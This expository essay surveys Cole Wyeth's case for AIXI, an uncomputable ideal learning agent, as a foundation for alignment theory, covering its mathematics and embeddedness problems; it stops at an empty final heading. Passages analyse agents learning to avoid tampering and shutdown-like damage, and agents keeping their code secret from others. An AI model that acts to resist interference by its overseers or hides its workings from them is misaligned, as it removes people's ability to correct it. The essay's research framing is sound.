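# Cole Wyeth's case for AIXI as a foundation for AI alignment theory

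## What is AIXI, and what does Wyeth claim for it?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns to act from a numerical reward signal. AIXI begins with no particular knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every environment that a program could describe, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, so it serves as an ideal for reasoning about agents that computers can run. The theory of AIXI, its variants and the mathematics behind them is called universal AI (UAI).

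Cole Wyeth is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, supervised by Ming Li and advised by Hutter. He wants this theory to be at the centre of agent foundations. Researchers in that field look for mathematical accounts of agents, their beliefs and their decisions, usually for AI safety. Wyeth recounts in *We are confused about agency* (February 2026) that the field grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit.

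Wyeth makes the case in papers and in posts on the forum LessWrong. In the papers, Wyeth tries to make only claims that will still stand in ten years. Wyeth uses the posts to work out what to think, and the discussion under them often changes Wyeth's mind, so the date of a claim matters.

### Predicting with programs

Start with a predictor that only watches. It sees a string of bits and has to guess the next one. Solomonoff's proposal was to treat every computer program as a hypothesis about where the string comes from, and to give a program that is $|p|$ bits long the weight $2^{-|p|}$. One way to see why: if someone wrote programs by tossing a fair coin for each bit, every additional bit would halve the chance of hitting on that particular program. Adding up the weights gives the universal distribution, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write as

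$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $x$ is the data so far, $U$ is a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program), and $p$ ranges over the programs, without superfluous bits at the end, whose output starts with $x$. Solomonoff induction predicts by updating this distribution on the data. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, the weight of the programs that fit the data and then print a 1, divided by the weight of all the programs that fit the data. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which programs that conflict with the data drop out and the rest keep their relative weights.

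For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses, "fair coin", which takes 2 bits to write down, and "always 1", which takes 4. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so before any data arrive the odds are 4 to 1 for the coin. The predictor then sees four 1s in a row. That run has probability 1/16 under the coin hypothesis and 1 under "always 1". Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 1/64 for the coin and 1/16 for "always 1", so the odds are now 4 to 1 for "always 1". The probability that the next bit is also 1 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A single 0 would rule out "always 1", since a 0 has probability zero under that hypothesis.

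(A coin is not a deterministic program, and it may seem out of place in a sum over programs. It gets in as a short instruction to copy the rest of the input to the output. Printing 1111 that way takes the 2-bit instruction plus four bits of data, and $2^{-6}$ is the same 1/64.)

When it uses all programs instead of two, Solomonoff induction quickly converges to the correct predictions, as long as the data come from a computable probability distribution. If a predictor who knew the true distribution would make $E$ errors, Leike and Hutter cite a bound of $E + O(\sqrt{E})$ for Solomonoff induction, so the number of extra errors grows no faster than the square root of $E$. The choice of the computer $U$ affects the weights, since a program can be short in one language and long in another, but with enough data this difference stops mattering for pure prediction.

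### From prediction to action

An agent also affects what it sees. In each cycle $t$ of Hutter's setting, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A hypothesis is now an environment $\nu$, a program-like rule that assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions. The only structural requirement is that percepts cannot depend on future actions.

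This is a much wider class than most RL theory allows. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that RL theory usually assumes the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. In AIXI's environments, the next percept may depend on the whole history, so something the agent did a million cycles ago can still affect it.

AIXI averages over all of these environments:

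$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The left side is the probability that AIXI gives to the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below, and $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) makes the common choice of a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. The mixture $\xi$ is thus the counterpart of $M$ for interactive environments instead of strings.

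What remains is to choose actions. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps every history to an action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the value of a policy in a form that, for the mixture $\xi$, reads

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \sum_{h_{1:t}} \gamma_t\, r_t\, \xi^{\pi}(h_{1:t}), \qquad \pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

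The inner sum runs over every possible history $h_{1:t}$ of length $t$, and $\xi^{\pi}(h_{1:t})$ is the probability of that history when $\pi$ picks the actions. The reward at time $t$ is $r_t$. The discount $\gamma_t$ says how much a reward at that time counts, and the discounts must add up to a finite number so that the total stays finite. AIXI is the policy with the highest value. (If several tie, any of them will do.)

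The formula amounts to a search through a tree of possible actions and percepts. For each available action, AIXI averages over the percepts that might follow, assumes it will then take the best next action, and repeats this up to the horizon. It needs no separate learning procedure, because each new percept shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it and the next search uses the new weights.

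Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the value formula with a "perilous" environment, in which the agent has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 2. Each time it takes the second, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking the first action is worth 1, while always taking the second is worth only 2/3, because the agent is unlikely to receive the later rewards. The theory behind AIXI already allows for such stops. Some programs stop producing output after a while, and nobody can filter them all out in advance, so the probabilities in AIXI's mixture can add up to less than one. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that interpretation, and they also develop another, in which the missing probability represents ignorance.

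AIXI is often called optimal, but the term can mislead. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence as the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, because it maximises that average. This doesn't guarantee that AIXI does well in the one environment it actually inhabits, where the choice of universal computer can hurt its performance.

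*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) summarises the standard counterexample, the "dogmatic prior". This prior gives a large weight to environments that never give reward again once the agent departs from some fixed policy. An agent with this prior sticks to the policy, and so never collects the evidence that would correct its belief. Leike concluded that results of this kind undermine all the existing optimality claims for AIXI. Wyeth accepts the theorem but disagrees with that conclusion. Wyeth argues that the choice of computer encodes some prior knowledge, and that an agent that thinks exploration too dangerous is right not to explore. The agent still learns to predict correctly along the path it takes, so people could correct its misconceptions by giving it a suitable history. That seems a fair defence of AIXI as a description of rational caution, though it gives up the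 idea that AIXI succeeds everywhere from a neutral starting point.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

Nobody can calculate $M$ exactly, because no general procedure can tell whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print more. But we can approach $M$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight when its output turns out to fit the data. Solomonoff's predictions are ratios of such sums. They are limit-computable, which means a program can approach the right value by repeated revision, without ever signalling that it has finished. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which can be stopped at any point to give a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but you do not know how long that is.

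They regard limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, since an ordinary computer cannot even approach anything beyond it. AIXI as Hutter first defined it, with an unlimited future, is not limit-computable, for two reasons. First, two actions may have the same value, and refining the estimates may never reveal the tie. Second, the original definition of value assumed that the interaction goes on forever, which is harder to establish than anything a limit computation can settle. The first problem goes away if the agent may choose a policy within some fixed error of the best. The second goes away with the version of value in the formula above, which counts the rewards that arrive. With both changes, AIXI is still uncomputable, but approximations to it within any fixed error are limit-computable.

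That result puts no bound on running time, and what it can mean for the neural networks people train is a separate dispute. For the newer definition of value, Leike and Hutter's upper and lower bounds on exact AIXI do not meet, and in September 2024 Wyeth listed finding sharper bounds as an open problem. Wyeth continued to pursue this interest in *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions* (June 2026), an introduction, written with Hutter, to the mathematics of functions that computers cannot compute. Wyeth said when posting it that the project had wandered "down some rabbit holes" and that later work would stay closer to AI safety.

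### The thesis and its revisions

Wyeth states his thesis most boldly in the same list of open problems, where his "central load bearing claim" is that analysing agents similar to AIXI is the most direct route to understanding real superintelligent systems. He argues that a superintelligence that reasons in a Bayesian way has to pursue some utility function using a rich prior, and that anything that does so must share AIXI's basic structure. He grants that AIXI is an imperfect model of an agent embedded in its world, and compares it to the Riemann integral, which mathematicians later generalised but would have been foolish to skip.

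The claim depends heavily on the word "Bayesian". If a system holds something like explicit beliefs and uses them to plan, the structural similarity follows more or less by definition. The argument gives no reason to expect that people will build systems like that, and Wyeth presented the claim as something the programme depends on, not as a result.

The introduction to *AIXI Agent foundations*, the sequence of posts that now includes the list, states the thesis differently: UAI "should serve as a central paradigm for agent foundations", and researchers should make the limitations that people informally attribute to AIXI rigorous within the theory. Wyeth compares this to complexity theorists' habit of turning their roadblocks into theorems, and expects that many of these limitations can be repaired within the theory or never arise in practice. The thesis is advice about how to do research,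 so one could accept it while doubting that real superintelligence will look much like AIXI. A precise account of where the model fails would be useful either way.

Around the start of 2025, Wyeth published a long post titled "Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI". Wyeth has since changed "Rebuttals" to "Responses", called the first version "a drastic overstatement", and conceded that many of the criticisms are "roughly correct but insufficiently formal". Wyeth therefore now has to prove AIXI's failures as well as repair them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) took up the best-known criticism, that AIXI stands outside the world it models.

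Many of the complaints about AIXI are roughly right, but Wyeth stays with it partly because of his view of what could replace it. Discussing *We are confused about agency*, he wrote that maximising expected utility works quite well as a theory of ideal agents, and that there is no reason to expect an equally clean theory of agents with limited computing power. Different models may suit different aspects of those agents. One commenter answered that flaws in a paradigm usually mean a better one is waiting, and that a proper theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are lifted. Wyeth replied that the commenter had described what such a theory would look like if it existed, but hadn't shown that it exists. Neither side has a proof, and someone who expects a clean theory of limited agents will see work on AIXI as refining the wrong theory.

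By March 2026 Wyeth was recommending AIXI, in *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, as "a sort of conceptual halfway point" between MIRI's style of thinking and that of machine learning. Learning and search are central to the theory, as they are to current AI systems, but its agents are powerful enough to raise the questions that worry agent foundations researchers. Wyeth also warned in the post that having built a career on AIXI might bias this assessment.

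The latest statement comes from the July 2026 announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth helped to start and that uses variants of AIXI to study risks and safeguards. In it, Wyeth provisionally takes a "modest stance". On this view, AIXI is "minimal", in that no simpler model would do, and still "rich enough" to express the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence. The announcement also expresses the belief that RL agents which keep learning over long horizons will converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but says that this still needs a more rigorous argument. The modest stance does not depend on this belief, because a model can contain every important problem without predicting what anyone will build.

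The claim is still substantial, and either half could be false without the other. AIXI would not be "minimal" if some simpler model posed all the same problems. The obvious candidate is textbook RL, but according to the announcement, its standard assumptions leave out irrecoverable mistakes. AIXI would also not be "rich enough" if some essential part of the alignment problem could not be stated in terms of it, and the first place to look for such a part is the boundary Hutter's definition draws between the agent and its environment.

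## Can an agent that stands outside its world model one that is part of it?

AIXI relates to its environment as a player relates to a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, and nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic". An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it acts on, and the world can change it.

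The dualism comes from the mathematics. Every hypothesis in AIXI's mixture is a program that takes actions as input and returns percepts, so none of them describes where the actions come from. These programs also can't contain an exact copy of AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis that says "I run on that computer over there", so it can't assign one even a low probability.

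The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who concluded that AIXI and AIXItl, a computable variant with limits on running time and program length, would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity. A robot running an approximation of AIXI could learn that anvils crush computers. But its planning assumes that it will go on picking the best action whatever happens, so it could not learn that crushing its own computer would leave it unable to choose actions.

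In Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Xia, who defends AIXI, suggests punishing the robot for going near danger and making harmless changes to its hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that its right arm slows down. Rob objects that some dangers give no warning, and that the robot would learn what its programmers punish, which may differ from what would destroy it. It might also notice that someone has to deliver the punishments. People can watch someone else suffer brain damage and draw conclusions about their own brains, but AIXI does not count itself as one mind among many.

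Rob adds that AIXI can hardly expect to die, because after a lifetime of percepts the simplest prediction is more percepts. Wyeth answers that this overlooks the programs in AIXI's mixture that stop producing percepts, an outcome AIXI treats as zero reward forever. Because of these programs, the probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) argues for reading the shortfall as a chance of death. Even so, AIXI would need evidence that connects the end of its percepts with the anvil.

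### Would AIXI conclude that its actions do nothing?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considered the anvil a mild problem compared with another. In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), Christiano imagines an approximation of AIXI running in an indestructible box, with one wire coming in and one going out. Once the agent has learned physics, two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- **Model 1:** The agent's outputs go onto the outgoing wire, and everything else follows physical law.
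- **Model 2:** The agent's outputs go nowhere. Everything follows physical law, including the computer in the box, which happens to put the right signals on the wire.

Model 2 is shorter because it doesn't have to specify where the outputs enter the world. Christiano puts the difference at 10,000 bits, which gives Model 2 about $2^{10000}$ times the weight of Model 1. The agent's actions change nothing in Model 2, so Model 2 doesn't affect what the agent chooses. Model 1 doesn't determine the agent's choices either, because many strange hypotheses are also shorter than Model 1. In one of them, the agent's outputs have no effect unless they include a certain string of bits, which brings a huge reward. An agent guided by hypotheses like this would behave erratically, trying one string after another.

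Wyeth has two replies. First, Hutter's hypotheses are given the agent's actions as input and do not have to predict them. As long as the agent sees its actuators do what it chose, its own choice is a simpler explanation of their behavior than any physical one. Second, hypotheses in which actions do nothing cancel out when the agent compares actions. Christiano argues that the strange ones would not cancel, but Wyeth finds his case unconvincing.

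The first reply doesn't fully answer the argument. A program needs no extra bits to read the actions, but it still has to specify where in the simulated world they go, which is what the 10,000 bits are for. Uncomputability is a better defence, because no program can keep reproducing the choices of exact AIXI, so Model 2 is not available to it. That defence doesn't cover an approximation of AIXI. Christiano grants that an approximation may be unable to run Model 2 far enough to check it, but he thinks it fragile to rely on an AI failing to realise something, especially if it can observe its own hardware. On the second reply, both sides agree that Model 2 itself drops out of consideration. Christiano calls it "outlandishly unlikely" that the strange hypotheses will cancel out, Wyeth expects them to, and neither has a proof.

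### Recomputing the actions

Hutter has always insisted to Wyeth that AIXI would not drop the anvil on itself, arguing that people believed in immaterial souls for centuries and mostly got along fine. Wyeth asked whether AIXI could learn what people learned when electrodes in the brain changed someone's behaviour. They eventually found that they had made different assumptions about what AIXI does after someone interferes with its actions.

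Hutter's definition settles what AIXI does after any history that AIXI could have produced, but not after an off-policy history, which contains actions the agent would not have chosen. The usual extension has AIXI update on the whole history and act optimally from then on. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game controller from a friend who has been playing badly. If electrodes force AIXI into bad actions, it will treat them like the friend's moves and learn nothing from them about its own future actions.

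In 2024 Wyeth proposed a different extension, which he now calls "hardened AIXI". The agent disregards its record of what it did and works out what it would have done:

1. Fix a rule for breaking ties, so that AIXI picks exactly one action after each history.
2. Compute the first action AIXI would take, add the percept that actually arrived, compute the second action, and continue up to the present:

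$$a^*_i = \pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}}(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{i-1} e_{i-1})$$

3. Choose the next action as AIXI would if this recomputed history were the real one.

The agent's real actions can still show up in its percepts. Suppose the agent computes "left" and then sees through its camera that its arm has moved right. AIXI can learn this mismatch as a fact about the world, which turns "left" into "right" under these conditions.

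Wyeth proved a theorem about this agent. Let $f$ describe the tampering, by giving the probability that each attempted action turns into some other action. Let $\mu$ be the environment, and let $\mu_f$ be the same environment with the tampering moved inside it, so that it receives the attempted action, applies $f$, and then responds as $\mu$ would. Write $\pi^{\mathrm{off}}$ for the repaired agent and $f \circ \pi^{\mathrm{off}}$ for its behaviour after tampering. Then

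$$V^{f \circ \pi^{\mathrm{off}}}_{\mu} = V^{\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

The repaired agent has the same expected reward under tampering as ordinary AIXI would have in the altered environment. This is because any series of percepts has the same probability in both cases. That probability is a sum over all possible series of actual actions, where each term is the probability that $f$ turns the recomputed actions into those actual actions, times the probability that $\mu$ produces the percepts in response to them.

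For example, suppose moving right gives a reward of 1, moving left gives 0, and interference swaps the two moves in one step out of ten. An agent that always tries to move right gets an average reward of 0.9 per step. We can also describe this as a game without interference, in which the "right" button gives an average reward of 0.9 and the "left" button gives 0.1.

The theorem holds for any deterministic policy, including a stupid one, so it can't by itself show that an agent will be careful. It treats the interference as part of the environment $\mu_f$, which AIXI can learn about if the tampering is computable, because $\mu_f$ is then among its hypotheses. The further argument that AIXI would avoid the anvil is informal. Wyeth assumes that engineers first show the agent plenty of data about the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its hardware. Since the tampering obeys the same physics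 as everything else, hypotheses that extend this physics to the agent's "brain" gain weight, and they predict that an anvil would interfere permanently. The argument also assumes that a very good approximation of AIXI is already running.

This is close to Xia's idea with the magnet, but it avoids some of Rob's objections, because the agent learns to fear losing control instead of being punished. The agent still has to extrapolate from small, reversible interference to total destruction, and there is no theorem about how readily it would. Wyeth also raised a complication he could not resolve. With more computing power, an approximation of AIXI might interpret its earlier mistakes as interference and seek still more computing power.

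Commenters questioned Hutter's comparison with people, who have pain to stop them from damaging themselves. One pointed out that people who can't feel pain do blind themselves, lose limbs and die young through acts much like dropping the anvil. Wyeth replied that engineers can give AIXI an equivalent by cutting its reward when its body is at risk, and that this signal would work before AIXI knew what it meant. He still expected a sufficiently smart agent to protect itself without pain, once engineers had kept it safe for long enough to learn. The commenters seem right about people, at least. If people avoid damaging themselves because of pain, their survival doesn't show that a dualist can learn to avoid the anvil by reasoning alone. By January 2025 Wyeth himself was describing pain as evolution's patch for embeddedness problems, and he thought some "embarrassingly small modification" might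 do the same for AIXI.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Hardened AIXI still treats its choices as coming from outside the world. A more direct approach is to run Solomonoff induction on the agent's actions as well as its observations, so that the same programs have to explain both. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent "joint AIXI". In their May 2025 paper on embeddedness failures, they prove their results about this variant, not about AIXI itself.

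Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can produce. The true history therefore lies outside its hypothesis class, and the usual guarantee that its predictions will converge no longer applies. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They prove that even when each percept just copies the latest action, there is an uncomputable sequence of actions for which the probability that the joint predictor gives to the true percepts shrinks to zero. AIXI's own mixture can't fail this way because it includes the copying environment as a hypothesis, and the prior weight of that hypothesis sets a positive lower bound on the probability.

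The predictor does learn any deterministic environment, whoever picks the actions, if it rescales its probabilities to add up to one and the interaction never stops. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this also holds for random environments. Researchers had long presumed that joint AIXI fails, but the paper proves this only for a hostile choice of actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know how the agent would behave if deployed, because it would choose its own actions and might never choose the ones that make it fail.

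Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, had already defined an agent that predicts itself in a different way. Their Self-AIXI has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture, $\zeta$, over the policies it might be following. After a history $h$ it picks

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI searches through all its future choices, while Self-AIXI optimises only the next one and predicts the rest. Catt and colleagues were not trying to solve embeddedness. They wanted a theory of systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program that trains a network to predict the results of its own search. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it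 in two.

They prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's if Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies that $\zeta$ covers and the agent is "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on how it values actions it doesn't take. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the second condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", and illustrates the problem with an example from another forum user. An agent that swims very well wants to get to the next island, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. AIXI would jump in, because it plans to swim. An agent that only predicts its later actions may be unsure that it will swim, so it stays on the beach and never learns whether it would.

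### Reflective oracles

Self-AIXI also assumes that its hypotheses cover its own policy, which raises an old problem. If two players predict each other by running each other's programs, the simulations never end. And no ordinary predictor can correctly predict a program that gets a prediction of its own behavior and then does the opposite.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines it for queries of the form "does this program, on this input, print this symbol with probability above $p$?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than $p$ and no if it is lower, but may answer at random if it is exactly $p$. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program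 itself will print A with probability above 1/2, then prints B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program prints A with probability exactly 1/2, the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle also assigns the probability that is missing because some programs never finish. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so agents that use them are too. In 2015, MIRI researchers used reflective oracles to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include environments containing agents as powerful as itself.

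The August 2025 paper applies these oracles to the "grain of truth" problem, which the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies will learn to predict each other if those beliefs give some weight to what the others actually do. It is hard to find a wide class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Wyeth and colleagues construct one that includes every computable strategy, completing a solution that Leike, Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published in 2016. When the players know the game and repeat it forever, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In unknown games, Bayesian players may explore too little, so the players in the paper use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current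 weight, acts on it for a while, and draws again.

The same construction satisfies Self-AIXI's first assumption by providing a class that contains the agent's own policy. The second assumption has not been proved for any combination of classes. The results about several players also require them all to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. Relying on one oracle is easier to accept for a single agent, which can use it to model both itself and its surroundings.

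Wyeth explained in *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* that he had been relying on these results before they appeared. The July 2025 post combines them with the idea behind joint AIXI. Its agent does "AEDT with respect to rOSI". Under AEDT (action evidential decision theory), the agent chooses one action at a time, treats that choice as evidence about the world, and predicts its later actions instead of planning them. Its predictions come from rOSI (reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction), applied here to the joint record of actions and percepts. With the oracle, the agent's hypotheses include its own behaviour, so the failure that Wyeth and Hutter proved for joint AIXI no longer arises.

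Wyeth gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it trusts its plans completely and can't learn that it sometimes fails to follow them. The new agent learns that it misbehaves there and predicts that it will do so again. But the same caution may make it hesitate when it has no reason to, like the swimmer who stays on the beach.

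Wyeth tried to prove that an agent choosing in this way will do almost as well as an optimal planner if it is confident enough that it will keep doing so. He has since marked the theorem as "currently broken". The proof doesn't account for the possibility that the agent undervalues actions it doesn't expect to take, and Wyeth doubts that the result is true as stated. So the construction fixes the problem with prediction, but nobody has shown that the agent performs as well as AIXI in the cases where dualism does no harm.

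A team mostly from Google, including Hutter, reached similar ideas independently. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) form beliefs about whole "universes" that include themselves. A universe containing two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one containing two unrelated agents, so a preference for simplicity leads each agent to expect that others like it will act as it does. Suppose two copies of an AI play the prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but defecting is the rational choice in classical game theory because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. An embedded agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too, and so has a reason to cooperate.

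*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such agents converge to a state in which each responds almost optimally given its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. The paper also offers the "Reflective Universal Inductor" as an alternative to the oracle. Wyeth placed the paper halfway between rOSI and logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

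### Readable code and self-improvement

Nate Soares of MIRI raised a problem that better prediction doesn't solve. In one of his games, a robot carries cargo worth \$1 and another agent, Omega, carries cargo worth \$100. Omega will trade only if it inspects the robot's memory and finds a simple program that is certain to drop the \$1 cargo. A tiny hard-coded program can win this game, but AIXItl never can, however long it trains, because it controls only its output and not the code that produces it. In a second game, the robot could cheat after a long calculation, but calculating makes it hot, and a suspicious partner with a thermometer will refuse to cooperate without having to read its code.

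Wyeth replied in January 2025 that such situations occur "approximately never in practice". People would also do badly if a doctor treated them only after seeing a certain pattern in a brain scan. A practical approximation could treat some of its own thoughts as actions, which would give it about as much control over its thinking as people have. Wyeth added in July, about the thermometer game, that an approximation that controls its own computations would learn how much heat they produce.

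Yudkowsky objects to AIXI's decision theory. AIXI reasons causally, choosing actions by what they would cause. Yudkowsky favours functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in copies and simulations. He argues that a superintelligence without such a theory would be open to extortion by one that understood its reasoning. Wyeth answers that a causal reasoner could foresee this and keep its code secret, or build a successor that nobody can exploit. If the other party predicts the agent by simulating it, the agent can't be sure it isn't the simulation, and Wyeth tentatively suggests that this gives it a causal reason to act as functional decision theory recommends. If the other party reads the code without running it, Wyeth considers the problem one of engineering. He also says he knows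 of no precise formulation of functional decision theory.

"Approximately never" is plausible for people, whose brains nobody can copy, but much less plausible for AI systems. A developer can copy a model, rerun it from the same starting point, put it through staged situations and examine its internal activity. Soares's trading game is still unusual, because it needs an agent that can rewrite its own code in a form the other side can read. But copying and testing are routine for AI systems, and Wyeth's replies address only part of that. An AI cannot keep its code secret from the people who run it, and they would not want it to. The argument about simulations works only if the agent can't tell a simulation from reality, and it doesn't help when two copies meet and both are real. By July 2025, Wyeth himself was citing games against copies as a reason to let an agent learn from its own actions,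 though he had not yet studied such games.

Wyeth mostly concedes the objection about self-improvement. Soares observed that AIXI assumes it will always be AIXI, so it can't represent an agent that redesigns itself and tries to keep its goals. Wyeth agrees that the original model "has nothing to say about it", and adds that an optimal agent has nothing to improve. He does not consider this the main obstacle to alignment, because an aligned agent only modestly smarter than people would already put us in a much stronger position. He would also like to delay self-improving AI, so he would welcome a proof that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves.

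One commenter replied that Wyeth had discussed systems below and above human level but skipped those in between, where teams of AI engineers could build the next generation of AI engineers. That case has become harder to ignore as AI companies delegate more of their research to their own models. The reflective version of AIXI doesn't settle this case either. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent approach to embeddedness, but it still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement.

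## If no computer can run AIXI, what can it say about deep learning?

In his January 2025 responses to critics, Wyeth called AIXI a "limit point" that real systems approach as they get more computing power. He doubted that the particular way a system deals with limited computing power would matter much to the important properties of early superintelligences, except perhaps where they improve themselves.

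One commenter objected that a theorem about AIXI doesn't hold for a computable approximation until somebody proves another theorem that carries it over. Wyeth called this a good point. (The commenter also thought that uncomputability plants a contradiction in every proof about AIXI. That part is wrong, since a function can have an exact definition even though no program computes it.)

In the long run, Solomonoff induction predicts about as well as any computable predictor, whatever the data. No computable predictor can match that, and so no approximation that a computer can run can either, because someone can always write a program that works out what the predictor expects next and prints the opposite. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) that a rival that gets this sequence right needs only about as much computing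 time as the predictor it beats. An approximation can still aim to predict about as well as predictors that use far less computing time than it does.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has a different objection, which is that the model leaves out uncertainty about logic and computation. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic can still be unsure whether a certain 300-digit number is prime. Solomonoff induction has no uncertainty of this kind because its definition takes the output of every program as given. The only uncertainty is about which program is the right one. Wyeth thinks Demski is probably right but doesn't count this against AIXI as a limit. He was also reluctant to switch to logical induction, which handles such uncertainty, because he wasn't convinced that it would last. The omission matters for deep learning because a network has to produce each prediction with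 limited computation.

### Is there a clean theory of limited agents?

If someone had an equally precise theory of agents with limited computing power, there would be less reason to settle for AIXI, which describes the limit of unbounded computing power. In the February 2026 discussion of *We are confused about agency*, people argued about whether to expect such a theory. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who rejects expected-utility maximisation as the foundation, compared the field to physics before Einstein, when physicists had plenty of equations that used space and time and predicted well but still needed new concepts. Ngo thinks researchers should treat the clearest anomalies in the current theory as clues to a better one.

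Wyeth replied that progress outside physics seldom consists of one elegant theory replacing another. He also considers AI safety fundamentally an engineering problem, more like landing on the moon than inventing relativity. Ngo conceded that his argument assumes there is a clean theory of limited agents to find, and recognized this as the main point of disagreement. Another commenter extended the moon landing comparison, placing safety research at about the stage of Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, with far more science than engineering still to do.

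Wyeth had compared agency to life, which has some common principles and many different mechanisms. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment, turned the analogy against him, arguing that a biologist who had never heard of evolution or gene regulatory networks would lack fundamental concepts, however many facts that biologist knew. He also argued that a mind able to change itself will keep some of its features and discard others, so researchers who study one feature, such as whether an AI trusts people, need to understand minds well enough to tell whether it will last. Wyeth thought it a mistake to study minds in general when the target is something like trust, because it is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to understand every possible thing of that kind. Programmers, for example, can write programs they can verify even though they can't verify arbitrary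 programs.

Wyeth put only 65% confidence on his claim that "confused" is the wrong word for the state of the field. His doubts about a clean theory rest on what he calls a bundle of intuitions from theoretical computer science. Elsewhere he has cited Blum's speedup theorem, which proves that some problems have no fastest program, because every program that solves them can be beaten by a much faster one. This gives his doubts some support, but the problems in the proof are artificial, and the theorem doesn't establish whether agents also lack a best method.

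### A predictor that nobody can read

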